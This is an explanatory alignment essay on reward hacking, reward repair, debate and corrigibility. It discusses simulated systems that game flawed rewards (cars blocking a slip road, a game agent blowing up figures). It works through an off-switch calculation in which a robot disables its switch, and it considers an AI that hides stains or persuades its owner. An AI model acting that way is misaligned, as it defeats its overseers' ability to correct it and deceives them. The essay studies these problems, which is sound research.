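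Suppose an evaluator working alone approves half of all programs that have a security hole. She then gets help from a critic that finds 60% of the holes, and is as likely to find those she would miss as those she would notice. If she recognises every hole the critic shows her, she now approves only 20% of the faulty programs. If the critic also raises false alarms about 30% of safe programs and she believes half of them, she will reject 15% of the safe ones. The help is often still worthwhile, because wrongful approvals do more harm than wrongful rejections when a system is strongly optimised for approval. But the system may then learn to write programs with the kinds of hole that both she and the critic miss.

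The AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* often approved wrong answers. A judge who tends to do this needs a critic or opponent that specifically corrects that tendency.

The helpers' training matters too. Like Wen and colleagues' story models, a debater trained to win is rewarded for making a wrong answer convincing whenever it has to defend one. For debate to work, its opponent has to be able to expose the mistake, and the judge has to be able to recognize that it has been exposed.

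### Repairing a reward that is already wrong

Better questions don't help with a reward function that somebody has already written badly. In a traffic simulation, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block the slip road so that other cars couldn't join the motorway. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn what to add to it:

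repaired reward = original reward + correction

The repair is a loop:

1. Train the system on the current version of the reward.
2. Ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Adjust the correction to fit all the comparisons so far, and start again.

A comparison doesn't show which of the two scores was wrong. Suppose the original reward gives 10 points for blocking the slip road and 8 for letting cars merge, but the comparisons imply that merging is better by 2. The correction could lower blocking to 6 or raise merging to 12. The method tends to lower the score of the rejected behaviour, because most known failures of this kind come from rewarding bad behaviour too highly. It also tends to leave scores unchanged where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. Both tendencies weaken over time, so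 that further comparisons can override them.

Without these restrictions, the repaired reward scored the reference policy's mistakes too highly, because those mistakes appeared in the preferred clips.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a robot watering tomatoes. It matched or beat every rival method in all four, usually with fewer comparisons, and the repaired systems did better than the reference policies. The method still matched or beat its rivals when the reference policy started out random, so the reference doesn't have to be good.

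They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free comparisons that judge how well each system acted and cover everything the two policies might do. The repaired reward must also agree with all of these comparisons. But a reference policy may be poor, so even a perfect repair by this standard could leave much to improve.

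In the experiments, a program with access to the true reward made all the comparisons, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The method was therefore using good feedback to repair a bad reward. If all the evaluators were drivers already on the motorway, they might prefer the blocked slip road, and their comparisons would give the method no basis for removing the fault. Even with good feedback, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made patients' outcomes worse in the insulin simulation.

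### Can a system notice its own mistake?

In a simple computer game, small human figures enter from the left, and the player has to get them off the right side before they die. The player can drill through obstacles or blow up the leading figure, which clears the way but kills it and any others nearby. Each rescue extends a yellow score bar, while an explosion brings up a large yellow frowning face, meant as a reprimand.

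A reward model was trained to recognize rescues from pictures of successful play, and it did almost perfectly on new examples. But it had mostly learned to detect the growth of the yellow bar. When a frowning face covered the bar in yellow, the model gave a higher reward than for a rescue. A system trained on this reward blew up all the figures.

The system could then correct its behaviour without asking anyone:

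1. **Notice the difference.** Another network learned to distinguish high-reward pictures in the system's own play from high-reward pictures in the original examples. It managed this almost immediately, but took longer to tell the first ten levels from the next ten. The system's successes therefore looked less like the examples than one set of levels looked like another.
2. **Relearn the reward.** The system added its own high-reward pictures to the training data as examples of low reward, and trained a new reward model.
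3. **Check the result.** A system trained on the new reward drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy. Its high-reward pictures were hard to tell from the original ones.

The first step can't show that the old reward was wrong. A system that found a new way to save everyone would also produce unfamiliar pictures, and relearning might teach it to avoid that method. The system could instead show the pictures to a person, or judge each option cautiously, by the lower of the two rewards. In the game, this caution saved nearly everyone, while a mixture that gave extra weight to the old reward was disastrous.

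A reader later reran the experiment to find out what the new reward model had learned. He used altered pictures, some in which the bar grew although nobody was rescued and others in which a figure escaped but the bar stayed still. A model that had learned to recognize rescues would give a high reward only to the second kind.

| Reward model | Bar grows, no rescue | Rescue, bar stays still |
|---|---|---|
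| Original | 0.578 | Near 0 |
| Relearned | 0.597 | Near 0 |

The system had stopped blowing people up, but its reward model still relied on the bar. Adding more pictures of explosions didn't help, even with 720 of them. The reader's explanation was that every rescue in ordinary play comes with a growing bar. Pictures of bad play can teach the model to reject explosions, but they can't teach it that a rescue counts without the bar.

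Adding at least 40 altered pictures of rescues with a motionless score bar, labelled as good, helped. The reward for these rescues rose above zero, and the reward for a growing bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191. To make these pictures, someone had to know that the rescue mattered and the bar didn't. If a repair has only changed behaviour, the old mistake can return when the surroundings change. For example, the relearned model would give almost no reward for saving people in a version of the game without a score bar.

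### Why would an uncertain system accept correction?

People can correct a system only if it lets them. A system that pursues a fixed reward has a reason to resist correction, because it would probably collect less of that reward afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a different arrangement, in which a person and a robot both earn the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. This gives the robot a reason to learn from her and gives her a reason to teach it. The paper proves that acting as she would on her own may not be best. For example, she might take an exaggerated detour round a rug to make it obvious that she cares about stains.

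The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner would value its plan at 10 points and a 20% chance that she would value it at −20. Switching off is worth 0. The owner knows which case is true and will stop the plan if it is bad.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan and prevents her from stopping it | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
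| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Leaves the decision to her | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

If she always decides correctly, the robot gains 4 points by leaving the decision to her instead of preventing her from interfering. If she decides wrongly in a share e of cases, and does so equally often for good and bad plans, leaving the decision to her is worth 8 − 12e points. Preventing her from interfering is worth 4 points, so leaving the decision to her is better if she errs less than a third of the time.

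The robot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often she errs. If she is wrong 5% of the time, leaving the decision to her is worth 7.4 points. But a robot that estimates she is wrong 40% of the time will value it at only 3.2 points and disable the switch.

The robot also has to take seriously the possibility that its plan is bad. Suppose its model doesn't allow for her disliking stains. It is then certain that driving across the rug is worth 10 points, so it will treat her reaching for the switch as a mistake. More feedback may not restore its doubt, because a learner with the wrong error model can become more confident in the wrong reward. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano similarly warns that a system and its overseer could become adversaries if the system infers values slightly different from those the overseer would reach on reflection.

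### Do small errors correct themselves?

Christiano suggests a different basis for accepting correction. He calls a system corrigible if, among other things, it helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. A system that tries to serve its overseer's present preferences should do these things, because she prefers that it does. It switches off when she presses the off button because she wants it to, without first having to work out whether she is right.

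He argues that such a system would also tend to improve. Suppose a robot thinks its owner would take off 1 point for a stain, when the true figure is 4. If its final goal counts each stain as 1 point lost, it will build a successor with the same mistake. If its goal is to serve her preferences, it will try to build a successor that estimates them more accurately, even though it doesn't yet know the right number.

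Christiano describes the result as a basin of attraction, like a valley where water from any slope runs down to the same river. The developers wouldn't have to give the system exactly the right values, as long as it started somewhere in the basin.

The size of the valley depends on the feedback. Suppose each round of feedback moves the robot's estimate halfway to the penalty that the feedback indicates. If the feedback is accurate, the estimate rises from 1 to 2.5, then to 3.25, and so on towards 4. But a robot that cares too little about stains might also hide them, or persuade its owner that they don't matter. Suppose each point of error in the robot puts the feedback wrong by k points in the same direction. Then

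new error = old error × (1 + k) / 2

If k is 0.5, the error shrinks by a quarter each round. If k is 1.2, it grows by a tenth each round, even though the robot follows the feedback. Feedback can therefore be quite wrong and still correct the system, as long as it is less wrong than the system.

Christiano's argument has several other requirements:

- The system has to predict what its overseer would object to. Christiano thinks this is feasible, because recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the deception. Yudkowsky suspects that it only looks easy to human beings.
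- Its predictions have to hold up in unfamiliar situations. Christiano mostly sets this problem aside, though he suggests training the system on cases chosen to make it fail.
- The error must not destroy the system's aim of serving the overseer. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would do so, and wants developers to build systems in which such changes are unlikely.

Yudkowsky also worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is weak, then apply the same principle in an extreme way once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, so he doesn't think the system would treat it as a rule to reinterpret. He describes his argument as informal and doesn't expect it to convince everyone.

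### Is there a similar tendency around human values?

Even a perfectly corrigible system might only help its overseer make her own mistakes more efficiently. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that a person and her AI system together can be seen as one agent, whose values may be a distorted version of her real values. This argument assumes that people can be wrong about their own values.

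Suppose a user is sure that her ideology is right, likes advisers who agree with her, and doesn't want to hear arguments against it. A corrigible system will correct its misunderstandings of what she wants, but it may also help her avoid those arguments. To conclude that the outcome will be good by her true values, we have to assume a second basin of attraction, in which people who start with distorted values tend to move towards their true ones.

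Dai also objects that if the second basin exists, a system that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong might end up with the right values too. Christiano's argument would then give less reason to prefer a corrigible system to this one.

One reader replied that the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. It is harder to be mistaken about broad principles of good reasoning than about particular moral questions, so people who start with sound principles may correct mistakes faster than they make new ones. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated, generously, that the equivalent of three people were working full time on how such reflection bears on the risks of AI.

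Another reader thought that a corrigible system at least avoids making a wrong guess about values permanent. Dai answered that people can make their own wrong views permanent, if they don't want those views to change and have a powerful system to help them. A system that learned values directly might even be safer in this respect, because people could inspect what it had learned about their attitude to changing their minds and see that the attitude was dangerous.

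A third reader asked whether there might be many stable outcomes, some terrible. Each generation would grow up in a society that AI systems had helped shape, and would approve the next small change. No one would lie to people or override them, and those living with the final result would have no complaints, but people alive today might be horrified by it.

The horror wouldn't prove that the process had gone wrong, since the later generations might know more than we do, but they might also have lost the ability to see what was wrong. In the rescue game, anyone could check the repair by counting the figures that escaped. We have no such count for human values, so the only people who could check the result are those whose judgement the process has shaped, or those who lived before it and may not understand it.
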